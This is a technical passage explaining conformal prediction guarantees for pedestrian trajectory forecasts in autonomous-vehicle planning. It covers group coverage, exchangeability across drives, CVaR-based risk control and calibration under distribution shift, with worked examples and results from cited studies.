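The exact rule made the radius only 3 per cent larger and raised the share of adequate calibration sets from 55 to 89 per cent, which is within sampling error of the 90 per cent target. At this sample size, there seems little reason to settle for the marginal guarantee. The radii are far too large for driving near pedestrians, because the predictor is crude and six seconds is a long time to predict ahead. They also cover only the final position, not the route to it.

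Long and colleagues also tested distributionally robust optimisation, which adds a fixed distance to the radius. Adding 1 m gave a mean radius of 24.9 m and enough coverage in 92.9 per cent of trials. But they chose the 1 m by hand, and to prove that an added distance is large enough, engineers need facts about the error distribution that they rarely know.

A two-level guarantee is still an average over pedestrians, a limitation that *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes for guarantees of this type. It accounts for the possibility that the company's recordings were unrepresentative by chance, but it does not guarantee the stated percentage for an unusual pedestrian.

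### Children who run

Suppose that 4 per cent of pedestrians are children who run into the road, and that the prediction regions contain 99 per cent of everyone else and none of these children. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99 = 95.04 per cent, so the 95 per cent guarantee holds.

Sorting the errors makes this outcome likely. About 40 of the 999 recordings show such children, and if the predictor expects them to wait, its errors for them are among the largest. There are 49 errors larger than the 950th, so these could include all 40 children and nine other people. Even the 961st error has 38 above it, so the two-level guarantee could also leave out nearly all the children.

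Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example of the problem. A doctor's forecasts could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

If a group makes up a share s of all crossings, an overall miss rate of δ limits the miss rate within the group to δ/s. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 50 per cent for a group that makes up a tenth of crossings, and for a group that makes up 5 per cent or less, every crossing could be a miss. Overly cautious margins lower the limit by reducing the overall miss rate. If the regions held in 99.6 per cent of crossings, as they did in the 2023 robot simulation, they would contain at least nine in ten of the children. But that figure was a test result, and the theorem guaranteed only 95 per cent.

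### Why no method covers every situation

An obvious remedy is to require 95 per cent coverage in every situation. Write x for everything the software knows about a crossing when it makes the forecast, such as the pedestrian's position, speed and height. The requirement is then

P( region contains the pedestrian | situation x ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every possible distribution of crossings and almost every x. Vovk and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that no useful method can satisfy it.

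Their results assume that the method must work for every distribution, the number of recordings is finite, and the exact situation x has zero probability of recurring. The last assumption usually holds when x includes continuous measurements such as speed and distance. Under these assumptions, Vovk proves that the prediction region at x is infinitely large with probability at least 1 − δ. Both papers consider forecasts of a single number, but the argument also works for positions on a street.

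Imagine two cities that are identical except that, in the second, pedestrians whose situation is extremely close to x end up 50 m from where anyone would expect. If "extremely close" is defined narrowly enough, 999 recordings from either city will almost certainly include no such pedestrian, so the engineers will have the same data and calculate the same region for both. A region with a 1 m radius may be right in the first city but is wrong in the second. Because the method has to work in both, and in cities where the distance is 500 m, it can hardly ever return a finite region at x.

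People can't move 50 m in a second, and a cap on their speed makes the region finite. By the same argument, each position that the pedestrian could reach must then be in the region with probability at least 95 per cent. The region therefore covers, on average, at least 95 per cent of the reachable set (all such positions). A worst-case planner can calculate the reachable set without any recordings.

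Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement of 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share s of crossings. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 1 − δs, with δ = 0.05. For groups of at least 4 per cent, overall coverage must be 99.8 per cent, so the radius has to be the 998th smallest of the 999 errors. For groups of at least 1 per cent, it must be 99.95 per cent, and 999 recordings are too few to give a finite radius.

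They prove that, when exact situations do not recur, essentially no distribution-free method can produce smaller regions on average than this crude solution. (Their bound also allows for methods that sometimes return an empty region at random, though an empty region would be useless to a planner.) The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes groups nobody would think to name, such as a scattered collection of situations in which the forecasts happen to be worst.

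More can be guaranteed if any of the premises is dropped. Lei and Wasserman assume that the distribution changes smoothly between similar situations. Under that assumption, their method's coverage approaches the target in every situation as the number of recordings grows, but the result gives no figure for the coverage with 999 recordings. The assumption is also doubtful at a kerb, where a slight difference in posture may distinguish a person who waits from one who crosses.

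Vovk points out that if the exact situation does recur, the engineers can calibrate using only its earlier occurrences. Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, but broad categories such as "child near a school" do recur.

### Calibrating by group

Vovk proves that sorting each category's errors separately guarantees the chosen coverage in every category. Suppose the software could recognise the running children before they run. The engineers would then have 40 recordings of these children and 959 of everyone else. For 95 per cent coverage in both groups, they would take the 39th smallest of the 40 errors for the children and the 912th smallest of the 959 for the others.

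The regions for the others would shrink, because they would no longer cover 99 per cent. Vovk's method also allows a different δ for each group, so the engineers could keep those regions at 99 per cent by taking the 951st error. The children's radius might be 3 m, so the car would have to slow down for a child at the kerb but could still pass an adult at 30 km/h.

A radius based on 40 recordings is unreliable, though, because the true coverage for the children follows a Beta(39, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points instead of 0.7. A two-level guarantee with δ = β = 0.05 needs 59 recordings of such children, or about 1,475 recordings in all if 4 per cent of them show one. With the union bound over ten steps, even a marginal guarantee needs 199 recordings of such children, or about 5,000 in all.

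The engineers also have to define the groups using information the car has when it makes the forecast. That can include whether a pedestrian is a child, if the cameras can identify children reliably, but not whether the child is about to run. Suppose that 16 per cent of pedestrians are children and a quarter of those children run. Calibrating on all children guarantees 95 per cent coverage for children as a group, but the regions may still miss up to 20 per cent of the runners, because runners make up only a quarter of the group. That limit is four times the stated 5 per cent, though much lower than under the original guarantee, which allowed the regions to miss every runner.

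Finer groups need more data. Six yes-or-no features, such as child or adult, day or night and wet or dry, produce 64 groups with fewer than 16 recordings each on average, but each group needs at least 19 for a finite region at 95 per cent. The engineers must also choose the groups before they look at the calibration errors. If they define a group afterwards to contain the largest errors, the calibration errors left outside it are smaller than the errors for future pedestrians outside it.

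Barber and colleagues also propose a method for overlapping groups, such as "all crossings similar to this one". It calculates a radius for each group that contains the new crossing and uses the largest. This gives useful regions if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the software describes each crossing by 2,000 numbers and "similar" means within some distance in that 2,000-dimensional space, 999 recordings are too few, and the regions cannot be smaller than under the crude solution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions the further option of replacing groups with weights. For example, the engineers could give more weight to fast pedestrians and require the weighted miss rate to equal the target.

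All these methods protect only the groups that somebody thought to define. Six months of recordings might contain only two people crossing the road backwards in wheelchairs, and perhaps nobody made a category for them.

### A miss is not a collision

The planning theorems guarantee safety when the region contains the pedestrian. When it does not, the car may still be safe.

The predictor expects the pedestrian to stay 1.5 m from the path, the region has a radius of 0.8 m, and the required distance is 0.5 m. If she walks 2 m along the pavement or back towards a shop, she is outside the region but in no danger. If she steps 0.9 m towards the path, she is also outside the region, but still 0.6 m from the path. The car breaks the distance rule only if she moves more than 1 m towards the path and the car is passing at that moment.

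Suppose, using invented numbers, that one miss in five goes that far towards the road and that the car is passing in one in ten of those cases. A miss rate of 5 per cent then produces a violation in 0.1 per cent of crossings. These shares would be much higher on a street where people often step out in front of cars. A planner that drives as close to the region as its constraint allows also turns more misses into violations than one that leaves extra room.

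As long as a plan exists at every step, δ is therefore only an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe crossing. Together with the loose union bound, this probably explains why planners failed in only about 1 per cent of runs in the simulations by Lindemann and colleagues and by Tonkens and colleagues. δ also cannot be used to rank planners by safety, because two planners with δ = 0.05 could have very different collision rates, and one with δ = 0.1 might be safer than both.

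### How large the misses are

Coverage counts an error of 0.81 m and an error of 8 m equally as misses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) depends on the size of the errors. At the 95 per cent level, it is the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

In the example, the worst 5 per cent are about 50 errors. If 40 of them are in forecasts for the running children and average 3 m, and the other ten average 1.2 m, the CVaR is about 2.6 m, compared with a conformal radius of 0.8 m. Using the CVaR as the margin would take the children into account without anyone identifying them as a group. But the same margin would apply to every pedestrian, so the car would have to keep 3.1 m from each forecast position and slow down for every adult at the kerb.

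Conformal risk control is an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. It chooses the smallest margin λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ θ

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on recording i, B is the largest possible loss, and θ is the permitted average. If a miss counts as 1 and everything else as 0, B = 1. With 999 recordings and θ = 0.05, the rule permits 49 recorded misses, which gives the 950th error again. For other losses, the engineers need to know B, because the loss on the next crossing could be as large as B.

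*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends this rule to CVaR and other risk measures that give more weight to worse outcomes. At the 90 per cent level, CVaR gives the worst tenth of the losses a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of zero. Eom and Ersal define the loss as the forecast error minus the margin and require its CVaR to be at most zero, so the margin must be at least the average of the worst tenth of the errors.

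This needs assumptions that ordinary conformal prediction does not. In one simulation, Eom and Ersal restricted the positions so that B was 5 m. With their 1,000 calibration examples, that adds about 5 cm to the margin, while a B of 50 m would add about 50 cm. The weights also depend on the true distribution of the losses, which they estimated from 100 separate examples. They saw no meaningful improvement with 1,000. Their proof assumes that the weights use the true distribution, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice.

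Eom and Ersal tested the planner in 1,000 simulated runs in which a round obstacle with a radius of 2 m moved towards the car in a straight line. They deliberately shifted the forecasts by 0.5 m in both directions. A comparison planner that estimated its risk from these faulty forecasts avoided the obstacle in 67.5 per cent of runs. The conformal planner avoided it in every run but broke its CVaR limit in 6.0 per cent of them when they calculated the risk separately for each obstacle trajectory. They explain that the guarantee is marginal, so it limits the risk averaged over all trajectories, not the risk for each one.

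An obstacle that moves in a straight line and ignores the car is much easier to avoid than a pedestrian. The method also limits the risk at each time step separately, so it gives no bound for the whole crossing. Its loss is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, so a 3 m error counts the same whether a child ran away from the road or into it. A loss based on impact speed would track harm more closely, but to calculate it, the engineers would need to know how the car would have driven in each recorded crossing as well as where the pedestrian went.

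## Exchangeability and what counts as one observation

The guarantee assumes that the forecast errors from the 999 recorded crossings and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. In symbols, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1:

(R₁, …, Rₙ₊₁) has the same distribution as (R_σ(1), …, R_σ(n+1))

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the variables record forecasts at two crossings, with 1 for a miss. Both forecasts miss with probability 1/8, neither misses with probability 1/8, only the first misses with probability 3/8, and only the second misses with probability 3/8. Swapping the two crossings leaves these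 probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each forecast misses half the time overall, but the second misses only a quarter of the time when the first has missed.

Forecast outcomes can have identical distributions without being exchangeable. Suppose that three forecasts each miss with probability 1/2, the first two always have the same outcome, and the third is independent of them. Swapping the second and third changes the joint distribution, because the first and third would then always agree. Forecasts for two time windows from one drive and a third from another can behave like this.

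### The step in the proof

The conformal proof requires the new crossing's error to be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Exchangeability ensures this. If the engineers know all 1,000 errors but not which crossing each came from, all 1,000! ways of assigning the errors to the crossings are equally likely. Any particular error is assigned to the new crossing in 999! of them, so it belongs to that crossing with probability 999!/1,000! = 1/1,000.

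Only this step uses exchangeability. The rest of the proof is counting, which works for any list of numbers. If people run more often on the new street, the predictor's error there is more likely to be one of the largest, and the figure of 1/1,000 is wrong. Only the errors in the calibration data and at the new crossing need to be exchangeable, so the engineers can train the predictor on quite different streets.

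### One hundred drives and 5,000 windows

Suppose a company records 100 drives and cuts each into 50 overlapping windows, in which the predictor observes a few seconds of movement and forecasts the next few. The resulting 5,000 errors do not support a δ of 1/5,001, because they are not exchangeable with an error from a new drive. Neighbouring windows share most of their seconds, and all the windows from one drive share its weather, its streets and some of its pedestrians. A window with a large error therefore probably has neighbours with large errors, while a window from a new drive has no neighbours in the calibration data.

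*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the same problem for pupils sampled from several classrooms, and *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes it for repeated observations of the same patients. The classrooms or patients can be exchangeable even when the individual observations are not.

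If the 100 recorded drives and a new one are exchangeable, the new drive has the largest error of the 101 with probability 1/101. This is also the probability that a radius equal to the largest recorded error fails somewhere in the new drive. For a single window picked at random from the new drive, the failure probability depends on how errors cluster. It is 1/5,050 if only one of the 50 windows has an error above the radius whenever the drive fails, and 1/101 if all 50 windows do. A guaranteed upper bound on this probability that holds for any clustering cannot be lower than 1/101.

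Treating the windows as exchangeable is most misleading when δ is small. For δ = 0.001, the engineers would use the 4,996th smallest of the 5,000 errors as the radius. If the errors within each drive are nearly identical, that error comes from the worst recorded drive, and the new drive is worse with probability 1/101, about ten times δ. For δ = 0.05, they would use the 4,751st smallest error. The theorem by Lee and colleagues implies that this radius still covers a random window with probability at least 94.1 per cent.

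Even at δ = 0.05, though, an unlucky calibration set becomes much more likely. Suppose that 6 per cent of drives have large errors in all 50 windows and the rest have only small ones. If four or fewer of the 100 recorded drives have large errors, the 4,751st error is small and the true miss rate is at least 6 per cent. This happens with 28 per cent of calibration sets, compared with about 0.1 per cent if the 5,000 windows were independent.

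Several ways of using the 100 drives are valid. Dunn and colleagues consider drawing one observation at random from each group, here a drive, and recommend repeating the draw. Lee and colleagues keep all the windows but give each drive the same total weight, 1/101, divided equally among its windows. They put the remaining 1/101 on an infinite error, and the radius is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − δ. Taking each drive's largest error instead gives a guarantee for the whole drive.

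| What the engineers sort | Error chosen for δ = 0.05 | Smallest δ | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random window per drive | 96th of 100 | 1/101 | One random window of a new drive |
| All windows, weighted by drive | 4,798th of 5,000 | 1/101 | One random window of a new drive |
| The largest error of each drive | 96th of 100 | 1/101 | Every window of a new drive |

Whole drives may not be exchangeable either. If the company recorded all 100 drives on five days and the errors depend on the weather, each day counts as one observation, and the smallest δ is 1/6.

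People who cross together cause the same difficulty. If 20 schoolchildren follow their teacher across the road, the 20 errors are strongly correlated, and counting each child separately would give this crossing more weight than 19 crossings with one pedestrian each. Taking the largest error in each crossing keeps the number of observations at 999, and the guarantee then covers everyone in the new crossing at once.

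### Selected recordings and tuned planners

Engineers may prefer to keep recordings of near misses. If they calibrate on 999 of them, the errors are probably larger than usual, so the car will be too cautious on ordinary crossings. Discarding recordings can be dangerous. Suppose the tracking software loses the pedestrian in 5 per cent of crossings, and the engineers drop those recordings because the true position is missing. If the forecasts in them were all wrong, a radius that covers 95 per cent of the remaining crossings covers only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of all crossings.

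A selection rule is compatible with the guarantee if the car can apply it to a new crossing before the outcome is known. For example, if the rule selects crossings with a pedestrian within 10 m, the guarantee covers those crossings. A rule that selects near misses is incompatible because nobody can tell in advance which crossings will be near misses.

Tuning a planner on its own calibration data also breaks exchangeability, for the same reason as tuning the time-step weights on that data. If engineers try 20 equally good versions of the predictor and keep the one with the smallest 950th error, its radius is probably too small by chance. If the versions' errors are independent, the expected coverage falls from 95 to about 93.6 per cent. Real versions make many of the same errors, which reduces this loss, but tuning hundreds of settings could increase it.

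### Certificates for a drive session

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate by drive session. Their method certifies a trajectory the planner has already selected. The software uses forecasts to estimate the smallest gap between the car and any other road user over the next four seconds. Each planning decision's score is the amount by which this estimate exceeds a slightly conservative measure of the actual gap, and a session's score is the largest of these amounts. The engineers sort the session scores, pick one by the usual conformal rule, and subtract it from every new estimate. If the result is zero or more, the method certifies that the trajectory will not touch anyone.

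The proof assumes that the engineers fix the whole procedure before calibration, including how the planner generates and selects trajectories and its fallback behavior. It also assumes that the calibration sessions and the new session are exchangeable after the same eligibility rules are applied to all of them. Decisions within a session may depend on each other in any way.

Chang and Ahmed used 300 sessions from the nuPlan driving benchmark, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and randomly assigned 150 to calibration and 150 to testing. One version of the method estimated the gap from a single forecast. Another sampled many possible futures and averaged the worst 10 per cent (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

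| Estimate of the gap | Target coverage | Amount subtracted | Coverage in the test | Trajectories certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The certificates were far more useful with the CVaR than with the single forecast. The single forecast was often so optimistic that the method had to subtract more than a metre, which left many safe trajectories uncertified.

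The experiment used only one planning decision per session, so the session's largest score was the score of that decision. This didn't test whether the method works when a session contains many related decisions. A car that replans twice a second makes 7,200 decisions in an hour, and the largest score among them could be much higher than a typical one. The amount to subtract might then be so large that few trajectories would receive a certificate.

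With a 90 per cent target, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 90 per cent that all the lower bounds in a new session hold. In the remaining sessions, anywhere from one to thousands of certificates may be false. For a decision picked at random from a new session, the probability that the trajectory is certified but unsafe is at most 10 per cent. It is probably much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

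A passenger in a certified car would want to know the risk given the certificate, and Chang and Ahmed point out that their theorem does not limit this risk to 10 per cent. If 68.7 per cent of trajectories are certified, as with the single forecast, up to 10/68.7 = 14.6 per cent of the certificates could be false. In the test, only 1 of 103 certificates was false with the single forecast and 3 of 131 with the CVaR. These counts come from recorded traffic, which could not react to the selected trajectory. Chang and Ahmed also ran a simulation in which the estimated gap influenced the driving, but they used an uncalibrated threshold and claim no guarantee for the simulation.

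When they calibrated each city separately, the single forecast needed a correction of 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. They attribute the larger correction to several large errors among only 50 calibration sessions, so part of the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a correction calibrated in Pittsburgh would be far too small in Singapore.

### Coverage on unseen scenes

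Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, report that their prediction regions keep their coverage in scenes held out from training. They used ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian tracks from five scenes, and held out each scene in turn while training on the other four. With a target of 90 per cent, coverage on the held-out scenes averaged 90.9 per cent and ranged from 89.5 to 94.5 per cent.

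But they split each held-out scene into halves, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, so the calibration and test data came from the same scene and only the training data came from elsewhere. Conformal prediction should then give about 90 per cent coverage, however badly the predictor does in the new scene.

A poor predictor produces larger regions instead. In a comparison that used the same kind of split, the regions for the ETH scene had about 10¹⁶ times the volume of those for the ZARA2 scene. Each region covers 24 coordinates (two for each of 12 future positions), so the sides of the ETH regions were about five times as long on average.

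For a car, this result means calibration can work on a new street once engineers have recorded pedestrians there. It doesn't show that a radius calibrated on old streets will work on a new one. To test that, the engineers would have to calibrate on some scenes and evaluate on another, counting each scene as one observation. A 90 per cent guarantee for a new scene needs at least nine calibration scenes, and ETH/UCY has only five scenes.

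Zhang and Alanwar let calibration and test data differ in a second experiment, which used vehicles from nuScenes. They calibrated on half of the vehicles slower than 5 m/s, then tested on the other half and on the 8,644 faster vehicles. Coverage was 89.7 per cent for the slow vehicles and 99.8 per cent for the faster ones. They conclude that coverage holds or improves when speeds change.

They do not report a test of the reverse shift, from fast vehicles to slow ones, but their figures imply that it would be harmful. The threshold that covers 90 per cent of slow vehicles covers 99.8 per cent of fast ones, so a threshold calibrated to cover 90 per cent of fast vehicles must be lower and would almost certainly cover less than 90 per cent of slow ones.

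They attribute the high coverage to fast vehicles driving straighter and having fewer plausible routes. But they also find that the model's uncertainty about the route grows with speed. Perhaps the model instead overestimates its errors for fast vehicles. In either case, 99.8 per cent coverage is strong evidence that the fast and slow vehicles' scores are not exchangeable, because exchangeable scores would give coverage close to 90 per cent.

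Exchangeable variables always have identical distributions, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, so Zhang and Alanwar are mistaken when they write that the guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions. The guarantee does not need independence.

### Checks that can reveal a violation

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling any dataset makes it exchangeable. A random split into calibration and test data has the same effect, so good coverage after such a split mainly shows that the software works correctly. To find a violation of exchangeability, engineers have to keep the structure that might cause it, for instance by calibrating on spring data and testing on autumn data, or by keeping whole drives or streets together when splitting the data.

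A permutation test compares the recordings in their original order with shuffled versions. The engineers choose a statistic, such as the difference in average error between the first and second halves of the year, and calculate it for the real order and for 999 random shuffles. If four shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. This statistic can detect a change in the average error, but not a change that leaves the averages equal. To detect clustering, the engineers could measure how similar the errors of neighbouring windows are.

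In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) applied a test of this general kind to a well-known set of handwritten digits and obtained a p-value below 1 in 10 billion. Even a standard research dataset can therefore be far from exchangeable in its original order.

Other tests run while the fleet is driving. For each new crossing, the software calculates the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the new one. If the crossings are exchangeable, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 (with random tie-breaking). The software then bets imaginary money that they are not. It might start with a capital of 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever the share is below one half, and halve it otherwise. Under exchangeability, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) gives 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds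 for rejecting exchangeability.

If three quarters of new errors exceed the old median, this bet's capital reaches 20 after about 23 crossings. If instead an extra 6 per cent of pedestrians now run into the road, producing errors larger than almost any before, the miss rate rises from 5 to 10.7 per cent. Only 53 per cent of errors then exceed the old median, so the capital tends to shrink. A bet on very small shares would detect this change. Vovk stresses that the limit on false alarms holds automatically, but the power to detect a violation depends on the method chosen.

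Counting misses directly can also fail to detect a change in the miss rate. Suppose the engineers raise an alarm after ten or more misses in 100 new crossings, which gives a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time when the true miss rate is 5 per cent. If the rate doubles to 10 per cent, they fail to detect the change 45 per cent of the time.

No test can prove exchangeability from one set of recordings. A random shuffle of any list of 999 errors is exchangeable and could have produced that same list, so a test can only show that the order would be unusual under exchangeability. A test also examines only past crossings, whereas the guarantee concerns the next one, which may be on a street where the company has never recorded anybody.

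## Distribution shift that comes from outside the car

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the calibration data came from and the one the car meets on the road. Suppose the engineers recorded their 999 crossings on dry summer days in one district. The fleet may then drive in another city, in heavy rain, past a stadium after a match, or on winter afternoons when it is dark by five. None of these shifts depends on how the car drives. (Shifts that the car causes, because pedestrians react to it, need other methods.)

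A shift can change the mix of situations or what people do in them. A street near a school has more children than the recorded streets, but each child may behave as the recorded children did. In heavy rain, an adult may run across the road instead of waiting at the kerb as they would on a dry day. One of the common repairs works only for a changed mix.

### How far coverage can fall

Let D be the distribution of forecast errors on the recorded streets and D′ the distribution on the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

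TV(D, D′) = max over all events A of | D(A) − D′(A) |

It is also the smallest share of crossings whose errors would have to change to turn D into D′. One such event is "the error is at most C", where C is the installed radius. Its probability can differ between the two streets by at most the total variation distance, so

P( new error ≤ C ) ≥ 1 − δ − TV(D, D′)

With δ = 0.05 and a distance of 0.05, coverage can fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which doubles the miss rate.

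An ordinary change in who is on the street can reduce coverage by almost as much as this bound allows. The regions in the earlier example covered 99 per cent of other pedestrians but none of the running children, who made up 4 per cent of all pedestrians. If the share of running children rises to 9 per cent near a school, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, and coverage falls from 95.04 to 0.91 × 0.99 = 90.09 per cent.

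A larger radius can make up for a small shift. If the total variation distance is at most 0.03, the engineers can calibrate for 98 per cent coverage by taking the 980th smallest of their 999 errors, and coverage will still be at least 95 per cent after the shift. If the distance may be 0.05, they would need 100 per cent coverage before the shift, which no finite radius can guarantee. The total variation distance limits how many errors change but not how large they become. The affected 5 per cent could be 3 m or 300 m, so any finite radius might miss all of them, however many crossings the engineers recorded.

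### A new city and a new manoeuvre

The bound depends only on the forecast errors. People in another city may walk faster or wait less patiently, but coverage stays the same if the errors have the same distribution there. Long and colleagues, again using their simple constant-velocity predictor, found almost no difference in errors between nuScenes vehicles in Boston and Singapore. Ninety per cent of vehicles had errors below 23.9 m in Boston and below 23.7 m in Singapore. They explain that this predictor's errors depend on how vehicles move, not on the city.

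That is weak evidence about pedestrians. A constant-velocity predictor has learned nothing from either city, so it contains no local patterns that could be wrong elsewhere. A neural network trained in Boston may have learned where and when people there cross. Chang and Ahmed's corrections did differ widely between Pittsburgh and Singapore, though perhaps partly by chance.

Long and colleagues found a much larger effect when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight ahead and tested on turning ones. The 90th percentile error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 m. A radius meant to cover 90 per cent of vehicles covered only 66.9 per cent of the turning ones. Since coverage fell by about 23 percentage points, the total variation distance between the two error distributions was at least 0.23. A similar mistake with pedestrians would be to calibrate on people walking along the pavement and then drive among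 people crossing the road.

### Reweighting the recordings

If only the mix of situations changes, a case that statisticians call covariate shift, the engineers can give more weight to recordings of the situations that have become more common. Long and colleagues mention methods of this type, which need the likelihood ratio of each situation x:

w(x) = (probability of x on the new street) / (probability of x in the recordings)

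As before, suppose 16 per cent of the recorded pedestrians are children and a quarter of those children run. Near the school, 36 per cent are children and a quarter of them still run, which gives the 9 per cent above. The likelihood ratio is 36/16 = 2.25 for a child and 64/84 = 0.76 for an adult.

In the ordinary proof, each of the 1,000 errors is equally likely to belong to the new crossing. After the mix has changed, the probability is proportional to w. Weighted conformal prediction therefore adds up weights where the ordinary method counts errors. For a new crossing in situation x, recording i has the weight

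pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

and the radius is the smallest recorded error r for which the weights of all errors up to r add up to at least 1 − δ. The new crossing's own weight goes to an infinite error, which corresponds to the "+ 1" in the ordinary rule.

In the example, the 40 running children now carry 9 per cent of the weight, so the radius must cover nearly half of them. If they have the 40 largest errors, the radius is the 22nd largest error, which might be about 3 m instead of 0.8 m. The car then has to slow down for everyone near the kerb, including adults.

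The method restores marginal coverage of 95 per cent on the new street, provided that people in each situation behave as before. If half the children near the school run because their bus stops across the road, the weights correct for the number of children but not for their running. Every situation on the new street must also occur in the recordings. If nobody recorded a crossing in snow, the likelihood ratio for snow is infinite and so is the region. Situations that are rare in the recordings leave little usable data. If 20 of the 999 crossings were at night and the fleet drives only at night, the other 979 get zero weight, and the radius is the largest of the 20 errors.

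The engineers also have to know the likelihood ratio. They can estimate the share of children by counting people at the kerb, without waiting to see who runs. If the weights assume 36 per cent children and the true share is 40 per cent, the total variation bound allows coverage to be up to four percentage points below 95 per cent. The ratio is much harder to estimate for camera images, each described by thousands of numbers.

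Calibrating children and adults separately avoids this particular difficulty, because each group's guarantee holds whatever its share of the people on the street.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction doesn't require the engineers to know how the distribution changed, only a limit on how much. Long and colleagues use a limit with two parts, called the shift budget. Every error may change by up to η metres, and a share ρ of the crossings may change by any amount. The radius is then

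C = (the p-th smallest recorded error) + η, where p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ρ)⌉

(The version they quote uses a slightly higher rank.) This gives at least 95 per cent marginal coverage on every new street within the budget. If ρ is as large as δ, the radius is infinite, as before. But if all errors grow by a limited amount, ρ can be zero and the engineers only need to add η.

Even a small η affects the example car, which has only 0.2 m to spare when it passes the pedestrian if the radius is 0.8 m. If rain could increase the forecast errors by 0.3 m, the car may no longer pass at 30 km/h.

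Long and colleagues tested robust methods on the shift from straight driving to turning, with a target of 90 per cent. Two of the methods give the two-level guarantee.

| Method | Budget | Mean coverage of turning vehicles | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Robust, marginal | 5 m and 5% of cases | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
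| Robust, two-level | 5 m and 5% of cases | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
| Robust, two-level | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |

The theorem assumes that no percentile of the errors differs between the two groups by more than the budget of 8 m. The 90th percentiles differ by 9.5 m, so the budget was too small. Coverage still exceeded 90 per cent because the two-level method uses a higher rank than the ordinary one, which left some margin.

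The budget is therefore the weak point of these methods. Long and colleagues write that every robust method needs it as an input and that estimating it from data is an open problem. Engineers with many recordings of turning vehicles could measure the shift, but they could also calibrate on those recordings directly and skip the budget. Without such recordings, they have to guess the budget. Long and colleagues also tested the methods on photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog, using a budget that was sufficient for the mildest level. All the methods lost coverage as the level rose.

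### Calibrating for the observed traffic

A single budget for all conditions must be large enough for the worst of them, so the car is overcautious in the rest. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measure the current condition and calibrate for it. They assume that one observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, determines how the distribution has changed. They call this quantity the nuisance parameter.

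Before deployment, they train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the forecast errors that are typical of each value of the nuisance parameter. On the road, the software estimates the current value, generates synthetic errors for it, and uses them as calibration data. It then enlarges the radius to allow for differences between synthetic and real errors:

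radius = σ · (C + r)

Here C is the conformal quantile of the synthetic scores, σ is a fixed scale for the forecast, and r is a bound on how far the true score distribution is from the synthetic one. If the bound is correct and the planner finds a solution at every step, the car keeps its distance throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

With synthetic data, the software could generate a million errors and calibrate for a failure probability of one in a million, even when recordings are scarce. But the network that generates the errors was trained on a limited number of real crossings. If none of those crossings includes a child running out from behind a bus, the synthetic errors may not include one either, and r has to be large enough to make up for that.

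Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in the ORCA simulator, where a car in a two-lane corridor had to get past two moving obstacles. In the original calibration data, each obstacle stayed close to its lane. In ten shifted environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster and drifted sideways by an amount that differed between environments. The diffusion model was trained on five of these environments, and the other five were held out. The nuisance parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed, measured over a short initial period. Four of the five held-out environments lay between two training environments, so the test mostly required interpolation.

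They compared four planners, with a 90 per cent target:

| Calibration data | Allowance for remaining shift |
|---|---|
| One fixed set, as in the 2023 planner by Lindemann and colleagues | none |
| Synthetic errors for the observed condition | none |
| Synthetic errors for the observed condition | r estimated from test data |
| Synthetic errors for the observed condition | r calculated from a theoretical bound |

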